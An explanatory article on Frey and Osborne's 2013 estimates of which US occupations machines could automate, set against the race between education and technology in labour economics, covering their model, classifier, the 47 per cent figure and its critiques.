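# Frey and Osborne's Automation Framework and the Race Between Education and Technology

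## Technology, schooling and wages: the background

Frey and Osborne's automation framework is a way of estimating which occupations computers and robots could take over. The race between education and technology is an idea from labour economics about the pay gap between more-educated and less-educated workers. New technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers while schools and colleges keep adding to the supply, and the gap widens or narrows depending on which grows faster. The idea is about four decades older than Frey and Osborne's framework, and economists have developed it mostly with data from the United States.

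In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael (now Maike) Osborne estimated the probability that machines could do each of 702 US occupations. They introduced these estimates with a short history of technology and work. Since electrification, they wrote, the story of the twentieth century "has been the race between education and technology", a phrase they took from the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz.

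Frey and Osborne give the example of offices, which adopted the typewriter only in the early twentieth century, some decades after its invention, along with dictaphones, calculators and the keypunch. These machines made it cheaper to process information, so employers wanted more clerks with enough schooling to work alongside them. On its own, that demand should have raised clerks' pay relative to that of production workers. Their relative pay instead fell sharply, because American high schools were expanding at the same time and the supply of educated clerks outgrew the demand. Frey and Osborne add that the machines hadn't made clerical work any less skilled.

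A few pages later Frey and Osborne are less confident. They argue that people have kept their place in the economy so far because they can learn new skills through education, and that this gets harder as computers move into cognitive work. They cite Beaudry, Green and Sand, who found that demand for skill had declined over the previous decade even as the number of highly educated workers kept growing. This leads them to ask whether workers can still win the race through education. In the last sentence of their conclusion, they write that to win, workers "will have to acquire creative and social skills", which are among the abilities their model treats as hardest for engineers to reproduce.

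The paper uses "race" in two senses. In its account of office work, the race is between the supply of educated workers and the demand for them, and the outcome affects relative pay. By the end of the paper, the race is between workers and machines, and workers' jobs are at stake. The two races can have different outcomes. If machines took over much of what college graduates do, employers would want fewer graduates and the pay gap would narrow, just as it does when the supply of graduates grows faster than demand, but graduates would probably be worse off.

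Frey and Osborne's framework is an attempt to determine which work machines can do. The race model addresses the separate question of whether schools and colleges produce skills as fast as technology raises the demand for them. The first question bears on the second because the skills that employers pay for depend partly on what machines can already do more cheaply. A fall in the US pay gap after 2022 has made it more pressing to understand this connection.

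### The college wage premium

Economists usually track the race between education and technology with the college wage premium, the gap between the average pay of college graduates and that of high school graduates. This gap can change even when the amount employers pay for a degree does not. For example, if college graduates in the workforce become older on average, their average pay will rise because experienced workers earn more.

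Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, sorted American workers into 320 groups by sex, schooling and years of potential work experience. They calculated the average weekly wage of full-time workers in each group, then combined the groups using the same weights for all 25 years. A change in their wage premium therefore reflects a change in pay for a fixed mix of workers. Other researchers use hourly pay, a different survey or a different adjustment, so premiums from different data series are not directly comparable.

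Economists usually report the college premium in logarithms. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of wages, which is close to one per cent for small changes. Katz and Murphy treat the two as the same when they describe their wage changes, as many economists do. The approximation is inaccurate for large gaps. A premium of 0.60, or 60 log points, means that college pay is e^0.60 ≈ 1.82 times high school pay, or 82 per cent higher.

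Log points are less intuitive than percentages, but successive changes can be added together. A rise of 20 log points followed by a fall of 20 log points returns the premium to its starting level, whereas a 20 per cent rise in pay followed by a 20 per cent fall leaves pay lower than it began.

### Supply, demand and skill bias

Relative supply is the amount of college labour divided by the amount of high school labour. Katz and Murphy measured both in hours, counting everyone who had worked at least a week in the year, including the part-time and self-employed workers they left out of their wage figures. People who started college but never finished belong to neither group, so Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, assigned half of them to each.

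Relative demand is how strongly employers favour college workers at given wages. Economists can't observe it directly, so they infer it from relative pay and supply. If college workers become more plentiful and their relative pay still rises, employers' demand for them must have grown faster than their numbers. The weakness of this method is that the estimate can also include the effects of anything else that changes relative pay. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this, and name unions, minimum wages and norms about fair pay as possible influences.

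A change in the premium is also ambiguous without figures on supply, because the premium can fall either when supply grows faster or when demand grows more slowly.

In the race model, demand for skills keeps growing because of skill-biased technological change, meaning technological change that raises the demand for more-educated workers relative to less-educated ones. A new machine can create work for both groups and still be skill-biased, as long as it creates proportionally more for the more educated.

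Technology doesn't necessarily favour educated workers. Frey and Osborne describe how nineteenth-century factories replaced skilled artisans with larger numbers of less skilled workers. In one artisan's shop, two men spent 118 man-hours making a plough, in 11 distinct operations. A mechanised factory split the work into 97 tasks among 52 workers and needed only 3.75 man-hours. Most of the factory's workers needed only a fraction of what the artisan knew, a result of splitting up the craft that economic historians call deskilling. Whether technology favours the educated in a given period is therefore an empirical question, and Frey and Osborne think the answer has changed more than once.

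Skill bias has another weakness as an explanation. Firms and industries that adopted computers also hired more college graduates, and economists often took this as evidence of skill-biased technological change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, echo earlier critics in pointing out that this only labels the correlation. It doesn't explain what computers do, or what people do with them, that makes graduates more useful. Explaining that requires looking at the work itself.

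### Tasks, occupations and skills

Most of this literature relies on definitions from the economist David Autor. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (2013), he defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as part of a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. An occupation is then a bundle of tasks that one person does for pay.

One of his examples is the airline gate agent. Check-in machines now assign seats and print boarding passes, which agents used to do. The same computer systems help agents find alternative flights quickly and issue new tickets. Machines have replaced the agent in some tasks and made the agent more productive in others, so the occupation still exists but involves a different mix of work. Distinguishing skills from tasks is useful because tasks move between people and machines, which changes what workers with a given skill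 do.

Whether companies replace workers with machines depends a good deal on cost. Autor compares two Nissan car plants. The plant in Japan used robots on many of its assembly lines. The plant in India, where wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level, relied much more on human workers, even though the same robots were presumably available to it. Frey and Osborne set out to determine which work machines can do, which is a narrower question than which work they will do.

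Both literatures use "skill" loosely. Frey and Osborne say in a footnote that they associate it with higher levels of education, ability or job training, and in the race model a skilled worker is in practice someone who went to college. But the creative and social skills in Frey and Osborne's final sentence are particular capabilities, such as originality or persuasion, and a degree is at best a rough proxy for them. A country could double its number of graduates, and so raise the measured relative supply of skilled workers, without making anyone more persuasive. Frey and Osborne's condition for winning the race would then still be unmet.

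### Routine and non-routine work

In their 2003 paper, Autor and colleagues described what computers do by classifying tasks as manual or cognitive (working with information) and as routine or non-routine. A routine task follows explicit rules, so a programmer can write a conventional computer program to do it. The grid below shows one job for each combination, based on the paper's examples.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
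|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Bank teller handling standard transactions | Lawyer drafting legal documents |
| **Manual** | Assembly worker repeating one operation | Truck driver on the road |

They expected computers to replace workers on a large scale in both routine cells. In the non-routine cognitive cell, they expected cheap information to make workers such as lawyers and managers more productive. A thorough search of the literature, for instance, improves legal research. They predicted little effect on non-routine manual work. The grid therefore offers an explanation that was missing from accounts of skill bias, which is that cheaper computers raise the relative demand for college graduates because graduates have an advantage in non-routine cognitive tasks.

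The cells describe tasks, and the jobs are only examples. A machine can take over a task without doing everything the worker did. Cash machines took over many of the bank teller's functions even though, according to the 2003 paper, they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting change.

Conventional software could do only routine tasks because its instructions must specify what the machine is to do in every situation it will meet, and somebody has to know those instructions before they can write them. The 2003 paper goes back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. Modern computers are much faster and can handle any information that people can put into symbols, so they can do clerical work as well as physical work, but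 conventional programs still have the loom's limitation.

People do many ordinary things, such as driving through a busy city or reading the scrawl on a cheque, without being able to state the rules they are following. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We can know more than we can tell." By contrast, an engineer can spell out in advance the whole procedure for monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. How hard a task feels has little to do with how easily it can be programmed. Long calculations are difficult for people and easy to program, but programmers could not write down how to drive, which most adults find easy.

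Programs that learn patterns from examples can do a task without anyone writing down its rules. Such programs existed in 2003, but Autor and colleagues observed that they had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne returned to the 2003 paper's examples of non-routine work, city driving and handwriting, and argued that engineers now understood both well enough to automate many of the tasks involved. Large collections of data had made this possible. With enough samples of handwriting, engineers can test whether a program reads it correctly and keep improving the program.

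Frey and Osborne expected truck driving and legal writing to be automated soon, but not persuasion. If they were right, non-routine work was no longer necessarily safe from machines, and non-routine tasks had to be divided into those that could be automated and those that could not. Frey and Osborne based this division on "bottlenecks", the human abilities that engineers could not yet reproduce.

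### The line of descent

Autor and colleagues (2020) trace the idea of the race to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's 1974 *Kyklos* article, *Substitution of Graduate by Other Labour*. Katz and Murphy built on it in 1992 with a supply and demand model of American wages. Goldin and Katz extended the account back to 1890 in *The Race between Education and Technology*, first in a 2007 working paper and then in a 2008 book of the same title, which most people now cite.

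In their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne used Goldin and Katz's account of the race between education and technology as historical background, and based their own method on the 2003 task grid. In the acknowledgements, they thank Goldin for her suggestions.

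## Frey and Osborne's model of which tasks machines can take over

### From written rules to data

Frey and Osborne argue that engineers can automate a task once they can specify the problem well enough to measure success and check for it easily. This test is looser than the one in the 2003 grid, where a task is beyond computers if nobody can write down the rules for doing it.

Translation is one of Frey and Osborne's examples. Human experts translate United Nations documents into six languages, and Google checked its translation programs against these versions to improve them. Data also helps with situations that engineers would struggle to describe in advance. Snow, for example, changes how a road looks, which makes it hard for a driverless car to find its way. Frey and Osborne describe a solution in which records from the last snowfall are stored and compared with the car's surroundings.

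Machines can also handle far more material than people in tasks of this kind. Symantec's Clearwell, a program for law firms, sorted more than 570,000 documents in two days. Machines don't get tired or hungry either, whereas a study that Frey and Osborne cite found that experienced Israeli judges ruled more generously after lunch. Detecting fraud requires processing a lot of material impartially, and by 2013 banks and other firms had automated it almost completely.

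From cases like these, Frey and Osborne conclude that, outside a few bottlenecks, "it is largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task", provided that someone gathers enough data. Their evidence is a list of successes, mostly in narrow tasks, which can't rule out obstacles they hadn't thought of. The data requirement is also demanding, because nobody keeps detailed records of how people do much of their work.

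### The production function

Frey and Osborne put the argument into a production function, an equation for how much an economy produces from its inputs:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) · L_NS^β

- Q is total output, which sells at a price of one.
- L_S is susceptible labour, meaning people's work on tasks that machines can do.
- C is computer capital, meaning computers and the equipment they control.
- L_NS is non-susceptible labour, meaning work on tasks that a bottleneck protects.
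- β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-susceptible labour matters in production. It equals the share of income that goes to that labour.

The equation measures labour and computing in efficiency units, so a worker who gets through twice as much counts double.

Autor and colleagues used the same equation in 2003, with routine labour in place of L_S and non-routine labour in place of L_NS. Frey and Osborne moved the boundary between the two kinds of labour, so that L_S now also includes any non-routine task without a bottleneck. (Their text makes this point about L_NS, which looks like a slip for L_S.)

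Frey and Osborne's model adds susceptible labour and computer capital, so one unit of computing does the work of one unit of susceptible labour. It then multiplies this sum by non-susceptible labour, so more of either makes the other more productive.

Under this structure, the wage for susceptible work equals the price of computing, p, as long as firms use both workers and computers. No employer will pay a worker more than p for something a machine does for p. If workers cost less than p, employers would hire them instead of using computers and bid their wage up. Autor and colleagues point out that the wage equals p only once computers are cheap enough to be worth using. Before the computer era, people probably did routine work for less than a machine would have cost, and their wages didn't depend on p.

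In both papers, technical progress lowers the price of computing, p, over time, and firms can buy as much computing as they want at that price. As p falls, they use more of it. Each unit of non-susceptible labour then has more computing to work with and produces more, so its wage rises.

### A worked example

If β is 0.5 and firms use computers, output is the square root of (L_S + C) · L_NS. The ratio θ = (L_S + C) / L_NS is the amount of susceptible input, human or machine, per unit of non-susceptible labour.

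Competing firms pay each input its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. This is 0.5/√θ for susceptible work and 0.5·√θ for non-susceptible work. The wage for susceptible work must equal p, so √θ = 0.5/p, and the wage for non-susceptible work is 0.5 · 0.5/p = 0.25/p.

At a computing price of 0.5, both wages are 0.5. If the price halves to 0.25, the susceptible wage falls to 0.25 and the non-susceptible wage rises to 1, four times the susceptible wage. Firms also use four times as much susceptible input per unit of non-susceptible labour as before.

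The wage gap gives workers a reason to switch tasks. In the model, workers differ in how good they are at each kind of task and choose whichever pays them more, an assumption that goes back to a 1951 paper by the economist A. D. Roy. The table shows four imaginary workers. Each can supply one unit of susceptible labour an hour, but they differ in how much non-susceptible labour they could supply instead.

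| Non-susceptible labour the worker could supply | Hourly pay when p = 0.5 | Hourly pay when p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 0.75, non-susceptible work | 1.50, non-susceptible work |
| 0.8 units | 0.50, susceptible work | 0.80, non-susceptible work |
| 0.4 units | 0.50, susceptible work | 0.40, non-susceptible work |
| 0.2 units | 0.50, susceptible work | 0.25, susceptible work |

Two of the four workers switch to non-susceptible work, but only one of them earns more as a result. The other, who could supply 0.4 units, switches because staying would pay only 0.25, but still earns less than before. The least adaptable worker stays and loses half their pay. Computers more than replace the labour of the workers who leave.

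Everyone in the model can find work at the going wage, so workers who lose out are paid less but never become unemployed. Frey and Osborne's equation therefore can't produce the widespread technological unemployment that Keynes predicted, which they cite at the start of their paper.

Wages can also fall without any change in the price of computing. If engineers overcome a bottleneck, the tasks it protected become susceptible, and the wage for them drops to p. At a computing price of 0.25, the wage would fall from 1 to 0.25. The equation has no variable for this kind of progress, so Frey and Osborne had to determine from the engineering which tasks were susceptible. They never estimated β or tested the equation, because firms had yet to adopt most of the relevant technologies. They scored occupations by a separate method.

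### The three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne drew their bottlenecks from research on machine learning and robotics and from a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They define non-susceptible labour as the total labour spent on three kinds of task: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

By adding the three together, Frey and Osborne place dexterous manual work among the tasks that gain from cheap computing, a consequence they don't discuss. Autor and colleagues had left non-routine manual work out of their version of the equation because they expected computers to have little effect on it either way. Taken literally, the 2013 equation implies that cheaper computing raises pay for cleaning a cluttered house just as it does for negotiating a contract. Frey and Osborne give no evidence for this.

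**Perception and manipulation.** Robots in 2013 could identify basic shapes fairly well, but they had trouble picking out objects and their properties in a cluttered scene. How hard a job was for a robot therefore depended partly on where it took place. Most homes are cramped and full of irregular objects. Supermarkets, warehouses, airports and hospitals are easier for robots because people designed them for large wheeled objects.

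Handling objects was harder still. A robot that managed a task once might fail on one of the small variations that came up when it repeated the task thousands of times a day. It also had to detect and correct its own mistakes, such as dropping something. Engineers had not managed to build robot hands as soft, yielding and sensitive to touch as human ones. Most industrial robots got around these problems with solutions that worked only for a narrow range of tasks. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that engineers would fully solve these problems within a decade or two.

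**Creative intelligence.** Frey and Osborne take their definition of creativity from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who describes it as the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are new and valuable. Programs could already produce new work. A drawing program called AARON had produced thousands of line drawings, which were exhibited in galleries around the world, and David Cope's EMI software composed music in the styles of particular composers. But programmers couldn't state clearly enough what makes a new thing good, so they lacked the measure of success that Frey and Osborne consider necessary for automation in general.

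Frey and Osborne also argue that values differ between cultures and change over time, so people would still disagree about whether a computer was creative even if programmers had encoded some values. This argument is weaker when applied to jobs, because an employer who wants a jingle or a fabric pattern needs one that sells, and can measure sales without deciding what creativity is.

Frey and Osborne's example of a subtle joke also suggests how the bottleneck might be overcome. They wrote that a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's to make such a joke, and a way to judge how subtle its jokes were. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they acknowledged that engineers now had both.

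**Social intelligence.** People use social intelligence to negotiate, persuade and care for others. In 2013, computers had difficulty recognising natural human emotion in real time, and even more difficulty responding sensibly to it. Frey and Osborne argue that reading faces and voices was only part of the problem, because programs also did badly in text-only conversations. Their evidence is the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which a judge chats with a person and a program simultaneously and tries to tell them apart. The programs had not yet convinced the judges that they were human. Frey and Osborne attribute this mainly to the programs' lack of common sense, which people find hard to put into words and programmers therefore couldn't supply.

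The Loebner Prize is an indirect test of the skills that matter at work. Its judges could talk about any subject, and they were trying to expose the program as a machine. A customer who wants a refund isn't trying to do that, and a program might handle the request well even if it was obviously a program. The failures in the contest were good evidence that machines lacked common sense in 2013, but weaker evidence that they couldn't do particular social tasks.

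Frey and Osborne also discussed the possibility of copying a human brain into software, which could in principle overcome the social bottleneck. They judged this unlikely to work within a decade or two, but expected it to have a vast effect on employment if it ever did.

### Simplifying the task

Engineers can sometimes avoid a bottleneck by changing the work so that it no longer requires the difficult ability. According to Frey and Osborne, they usually do this by reducing the variation between repetitions of a task. Autor and colleagues made a similar point in 2003, quoting the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "environmental control is a substitute for flexibility".

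Building sites are an example of an uncontrolled environment. Each has its own irregular layout, and the weather changes from day to day. Prefabrication moves part of the construction into a factory, where conditions stay the same and robots can do many of the tasks. Frey and Osborne wrote that this method was becoming more common, particularly in Japan.

One work Frey and Osborne cite for this, Linner and Bock's *Evolution of large-scale Industrialisation and Service-Innovation in Japanese Prefabrication Industry* (2012), gives more mixed evidence. Linner and Bock visited the factories of the four main Japanese producers and found that Toyota Home did about 85 per cent of the work on a house in the factory and Sekisui Heim about 80 per cent, so the simplification clearly works. But fully prefabricated houses had fallen from a peak of 18 or 19 per cent of Japanese housing to between 13 and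 15 per cent. Conventional builders also used many factory-made parts, which makes the total extent of prefabrication hard to measure.

The spread of automation also depends on scale. Linner and Bock explain that Japanese companies could afford automated production lines because they built thousands of houses a year. European companies, some of which built only a few hundred, had never sold enough to justify the investment. A technique can therefore be available for decades without spreading, for reasons unrelated to engineering.

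Warehouses offer a more successful case. Finding the way around a building is a hard perception problem for a robot. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, solved it by putting bar code stickers on the floor, which the robots read to work out exactly where they are. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), who worked at Kiva, describe the system in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*. A robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the item and packs it. Wurman and his colleagues write that working in a controlled, known environment greatly simplified the design.

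The warehouse still needs workers because picking up objects of every shape is a manipulation problem that the stickers don't solve, but it needs far fewer of them. Wurman and colleagues calculate that a hypothetical bookseller shipping 100,000 boxes a day could employ about 25 people instead of the 75 or so it would need with conventional equipment. This estimate came from the company selling the system, but at a real warehouse run by the office supplier Staples, workers filled orders at more than twice the old rate.

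In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne argue that most manual work has disappeared through redesign, using the history of street lighting as an example. Electric lights first reduced the lamplighter's job to flicking a switch on each lamp, and then substations controlled the lights centrally, all without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamp post. Someone who had assessed whether a machine could do each of the lamplighter's tasks would have concluded that the job was safe.

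The 2013 model has this difficulty too. A bottleneck makes a job hard to automate only while the job is done in a way that requires an ability machines lack. An employer who finds another way to get the same result can do without that ability. Frey and Osborne tried to allow for such simplification when they judged occupations, but they could consider only the redesigns that they and their colleagues could imagine.

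### What the model leaves out

Frey and Osborne do not try to estimate how many jobs employers will actually automate. Employers could automate fewer jobs than is technically possible, for several reasons.

One is cost, as with Nissan's two plants. Case studies that Frey and Osborne cite suggest that eighteenth-century cotton producers at first mechanised only in Britain, because British wages were much higher relative to the price of capital. They expect this to affect the timing of automation more than its extent, because they think labour is scarce and wages will rise relative to capital prices in the long run. Their own equation, however, implies that pay for susceptible work falls in step with the price of computing, so a worker always costs exactly as much as the equivalent machine and some people stay in the job at a low wage.

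Regulation and public resistance can also slow automation. In 2013, California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars, and other states would have to do the same. In 2011, the UK government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it. Frey and Osborne made no predictions about laws or attitudes.

Frey and Osborne are also wary of predicting technology, and recall that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. They say they avoid estimating how long the bottlenecks will last, but they had already given a loose estimate when they wrote that machines were unlikely to replace people in occupations with these bottlenecks over the next decade or two.

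The model also leaves out the jobs that automation creates. When machines make a product cheaper, people may buy more of it or spend what they save on something else, and either way employers need workers. In 2023, Frey and Osborne gave the example of copy editing. If software took it over, books might become cheaper and publishers might hire more people for other work. The 2013 equation can't show this because it has only one product, at a fixed price. Autor and colleagues had extended their version to many industries with different products and prices, but Frey and Osborne used only the simple form.

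The equation also leaves out new kinds of work. It only divides existing tasks between people and machines, yet Frey and Osborne noted in 2023 that most of the jobs Americans do today did not exist in 1940. Later task models include new tasks explicitly.

Frey and Osborne distinguished a destruction effect, in which technology replaces workers, from a capitalisation effect, in which companies move into highly productive industries and hire staff. They covered only the destruction effect, and applied it to the 2010 mix of jobs, because the technologies were at too early a stage to have left any record of their effects. The US government's employment projections rely on past staffing patterns, and none existed for driverless lorries. Ideally, they would have compared two identical economies, cut off from trade, only one of which had the new technology.

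The lack of data is a good reason not to forecast total employment, but it means that the estimates count only losses. Frey and Osborne thought the count was still useful as an indication of how much job growth the economy would need to make up for the jobs at risk. However, they also said that job creation, which they left out, had historically outweighed job losses.

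## How the automation probabilities were estimated

Frey and Osborne adapted their scoring method from research on offshoring, where economists had also tried to rate jobs by their exposure to a change that had mostly not happened yet. Alan Blinder read the official description of each occupation and scored it by judgement, while Jensen and Kletzer ranked occupations using standard measures of the work. Scores based on judgement are hard for others to replicate and may be biased towards what the scorer already believes. But standard measures can produce implausible results. Blinder found that some rankings based on them put lawyers and judges among the easiest workers to replace from abroad and rated telephone operators as almost impossible to offshore.

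Frey and Osborne combined the two approaches. People judged 70 occupations, and a statistical model used those judgements to score all 702.

### The occupations and the hand labels

The descriptions came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, whose 2010 version had 903 entries. Each entry lists the tasks particular to that occupation and gives numerical ratings on the same set of attributes used for every other occupation. The ratings come largely from surveys of workers and occupational experts.

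To match O\*NET to official figures on employment and pay, Frey and Osborne merged some entries, such as accountants and auditors, and averaged their ratings. They also dropped catch-all categories that had no ratings. This left 702 occupations with 138.44 million jobs and excluded another 4.6 million jobs, about 3 per cent of employment.

Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers then read the task lists and job descriptions of 70 occupations. For each one, they asked whether its tasks could "be sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought machines could do every task, after allowing for ways to simplify the work, and 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

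Thirty-seven occupations got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals, loan officers and fast-food cooks. The other 33, including surgeons, clergy, chief executives, plumbers and economists, got a 0.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found several of these labels hard to defend. Accountants and auditors were labelled 1 (automatable), although O\*NET's 17 tasks for them include interviewing workers, supervising audits and conferring with company officials. The rule required every task to be automatable, so a single exception should have produced a 0. Coelli and Borland also point out that Frey and Osborne's paper doesn't explain how the researchers' opinions were combined into one label, so nobody can repeat the exercise.

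Their more fundamental objection is to the wording of the question. The labellers had to assume that the necessary data existed, which left out the work of collecting information, a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 managerial, professional and technical occupations labelled 1, 12 had average or above-average ratings for "getting information".

### Nine ratings for three bottlenecks

The labels covered a tenth of the occupations. To extend them to the rest, Frey and Osborne needed information in the same form for every occupation, so they chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent their bottlenecks.

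| Bottleneck | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Eight of these measure the level of ability or knowledge that a job requires. O\*NET's examples for manual dexterity are screwing in a light bulb (low), packing oranges into crates as fast as possible (medium), and performing open-heart surgery (high). The rating for cramped work space instead measures how often the job requires people to work in one.

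O\*NET offered 246 such characteristics, and Coelli and Borland note that the paper does not justify choosing these nine over the others. The measures of creative intelligence, for example, could have included writing, design or complex problem-solving. The choice matters because the statistical model had no other information about an occupation, not even the task lists that the labellers had read.

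### How the classifier works

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, which scores an occupation by its similarity to the labelled examples. An occupation whose nine ratings resemble those of cashiers and file clerks gets a high score, and one whose ratings resemble those of nurses and clergy gets a low score. If an occupation resembles none of the labelled examples, its score stays near 0.5.

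The nine ratings place each occupation at a point in a nine-dimensional space. The classifier assigns each point a hidden number, f, which measures how automatable the occupation is and can take any value. Before the classifier has any labels, its estimate of f is zero everywhere. Each label of 1 raises the estimate at that occupation's point and at nearby points, and each label of 0 lowers it.

A covariance function determines how far this pull extends. The version that performed best, the exponentiated quadratic, has the standard form

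k = s² · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between two occupations, s² sets how widely f can vary and ℓ sets how quickly the influence fades. Two occupations at a distance of ℓ have a correlation of 0.61 between their values of f. At twice that distance the correlation is 0.14, and at three times it is about 0.01.

A logistic function then converts f into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

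An f of zero gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 2 gives 0.88 and an f of −2 gives 0.12. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so raising f from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only about 0.01. Since the classifier only estimates f, it averages the probability over the plausible values of f, which brings uncertain cases closer to 0.5.

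Frey and Osborne compared the Gaussian process with logistic regression, a simpler method that converts f to a probability in the same way but makes f a weighted sum of the nine ratings. Under logistic regression, a higher originality rating always moves f in the same direction, whatever the job's other ratings are. The Gaussian process also allows for combinations of ratings, so one rating might matter only when another is high enough.

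### Testing the classifier against the labels

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne randomly split the 70 labelled occupations in half. They trained it on 35, had it score the other 35, and compared these scores with the hand labels. They did this a hundred times with different splits and averaged the results.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots a classifier's correct detections against its false alarms at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen one labelled 0. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

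The Gaussian process had an average AUC of 0.894, meaning that it ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about 89 per cent of the time. Logistic regression scored 0.827. A second Gaussian process, with a different covariance function, scored within 0.001 of the first.

Frey and Osborne concluded that their judgements were "systematically and consistently related to the O∗NET variables". The test supports that conclusion, even though the labellers had worked from written task lists and the classifier had only nine numbers. If the labels had been arbitrary, the AUC would have been close to 0.5.

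But the test can't establish that the labels are true. If the labellers overestimated what machines could do in every kind of office work, the classifier would learn this mistake from one half of the occupations and repeat it in the other, and the AUC would still be high. Frey and Osborne also argue that the result is robust to small changes in the training set because so many different splits worked, but every split came from the same 70 occupations and the same group of labellers.

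They were also surest of these occupations, so these were probably the easiest to classify. The other 632 presumably include more borderline cases, and there was no test for them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) likewise concludes that verifying the classifications would take more detailed input from experts.

The AUC does not show whether the probabilities are the right size either, because it depends only on their order. Halving every probability would leave the AUC at 0.894, but no occupation would reach the 0.7 cut-off for high risk, so the share of jobs at high risk would be zero. Frey and Osborne also reported the log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes, and the Gaussian process beat logistic regression on that measure too. Like the AUC, though, the log-likelihood measures only agreement with the hand labels.

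Frey and Osborne acknowledge that a label is only a "noise-corrupted version" of the truth, which nobody can know until machines have taken over the occupation. They therefore let the final classifier, trained on all 70 labels, produce scores that contradicted some of them. For six of the 70 occupations, the score was on the other side of 0.5 from the label. Waiters were labelled 0 but scored 0.94, while surveyors were labelled 1 but scored 0.38. The other four were judicial law clerks, maids, hunters and trappers, and managers of transport and storage.

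Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, present the waiters' score as a success for the classifier, because the restaurant chain Eatsa opened without any waiters in 2016. Eatsa is evidence that a restaurant can be designed to work without waiters, but weaker evidence that machines can do everything waiters do elsewhere. One restaurant chain also can't settle whether the classifier's other corrections were improvements. The classifier disagreed with the experts about some of the occupations they felt surest of, so either the experts or the classifier must have been wrong about those.

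### From scores to 47 per cent

To turn the scores into a national figure, Frey and Osborne divided the occupations into three groups, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, and added up the jobs in each group using 2010 employment. About 65 million of the 138.44 million jobs were in the high-risk group, which gives the 47 per cent estimate.

| Risk group | Score | Share of jobs | Approximate number | Typical work |
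|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Above 0.7 | 47% | 65 million | Transport, office support, production |
| Medium | 0.3 to 0.7 | 19% | 26 million | Installation, maintenance and repair |
| Low | Below 0.3 | 33% | 46 million | Management, education, healthcare |

The shares add up to 99 because of rounding. The high-risk group also included much service, sales and construction work, which Frey and Osborne found more surprising. They explained that many sales jobs, such as cashier and rental clerk, involve dealing with people but don't require much social intelligence.

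The calculation counts every job in an occupation above the cut-off and no jobs in an occupation just below it. A hypothetical economy with 100 jobs shows how much this can matter.

| Occupation | Jobs | Score | Score after a small revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Drivers | 25 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Cleaners | 20 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Nurses | 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the original scores, clerks and drivers are at high risk, and the share of jobs at high risk is 55 per cent. After the revision, only clerks are at high risk, and the share falls to 30 per cent, although the average score across all 100 jobs barely changes, from 0.611 to 0.606. If the cleaners' score had instead risen from 0.68 to 0.71, the share would have risen from 55 to 75 per cent.

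Maids and delivery drivers scored 0.69, transit bus drivers 0.67 and janitors 0.66, all just below the 0.7 threshold for high risk. The labellers had given both groups of drivers a 1, meaning automatable, but none of their jobs count towards the 47 per cent of US employment classed as high risk.

Coelli and Borland recalculated the national figure with different cut-offs. Their employment data exclude the self-employed, so their figure at 0.7, 48.2 per cent, differs from the original. Their figure rises to 64.2 per cent at a cut-off of 0.5 and falls to 31.2 per cent at 0.9. There is no basis in the method for choosing 0.7 over the other cut-offs.

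### What individual scores mean

The paper's appendix lists the score of every occupation. These six cover the range from top to bottom:

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 |
| Recreational therapists | 0.0028 |

The translators' score is odd, given that Frey and Osborne used machine translation as an example of what data had made possible. Some similar occupations also have very different scores. Barbers scored 0.80, but the category for hairdressers, hairstylists and cosmetologists scored 0.11. Computer programmers scored 0.48 and software application developers 0.042.

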